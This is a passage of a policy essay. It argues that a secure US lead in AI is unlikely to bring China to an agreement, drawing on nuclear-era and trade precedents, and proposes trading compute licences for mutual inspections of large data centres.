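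Some supporters of tight controls think a secure American lead would make an agreement more likely. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. He thought China would accept because it could no longer hope to overtake the United States.

However, a country that has just learned it will lose for good has its strongest reason to sabotage the winner, and it may doubt that the winner will keep any promise after gaining overwhelming power. The United States would therefore have to make the offer early and include something it couldn't easily take back.

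The nuclear precedent gives the idea little support. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to put atomic technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. The trade truce at Busan in 2025 also came after each side had shown it could hurt the other.

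These cases suggest that countries bargain more readily when both have something to trade. Without giving up its lead, the United States could offer licences for rented compute in return for inspections of the largest Chinese data centres, and accept inspections of its own. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), AI was already on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. The two governments could discuss such an exchange, starting with a few sites on each side, in the dialogue on AI risks that came out of that year's summits.
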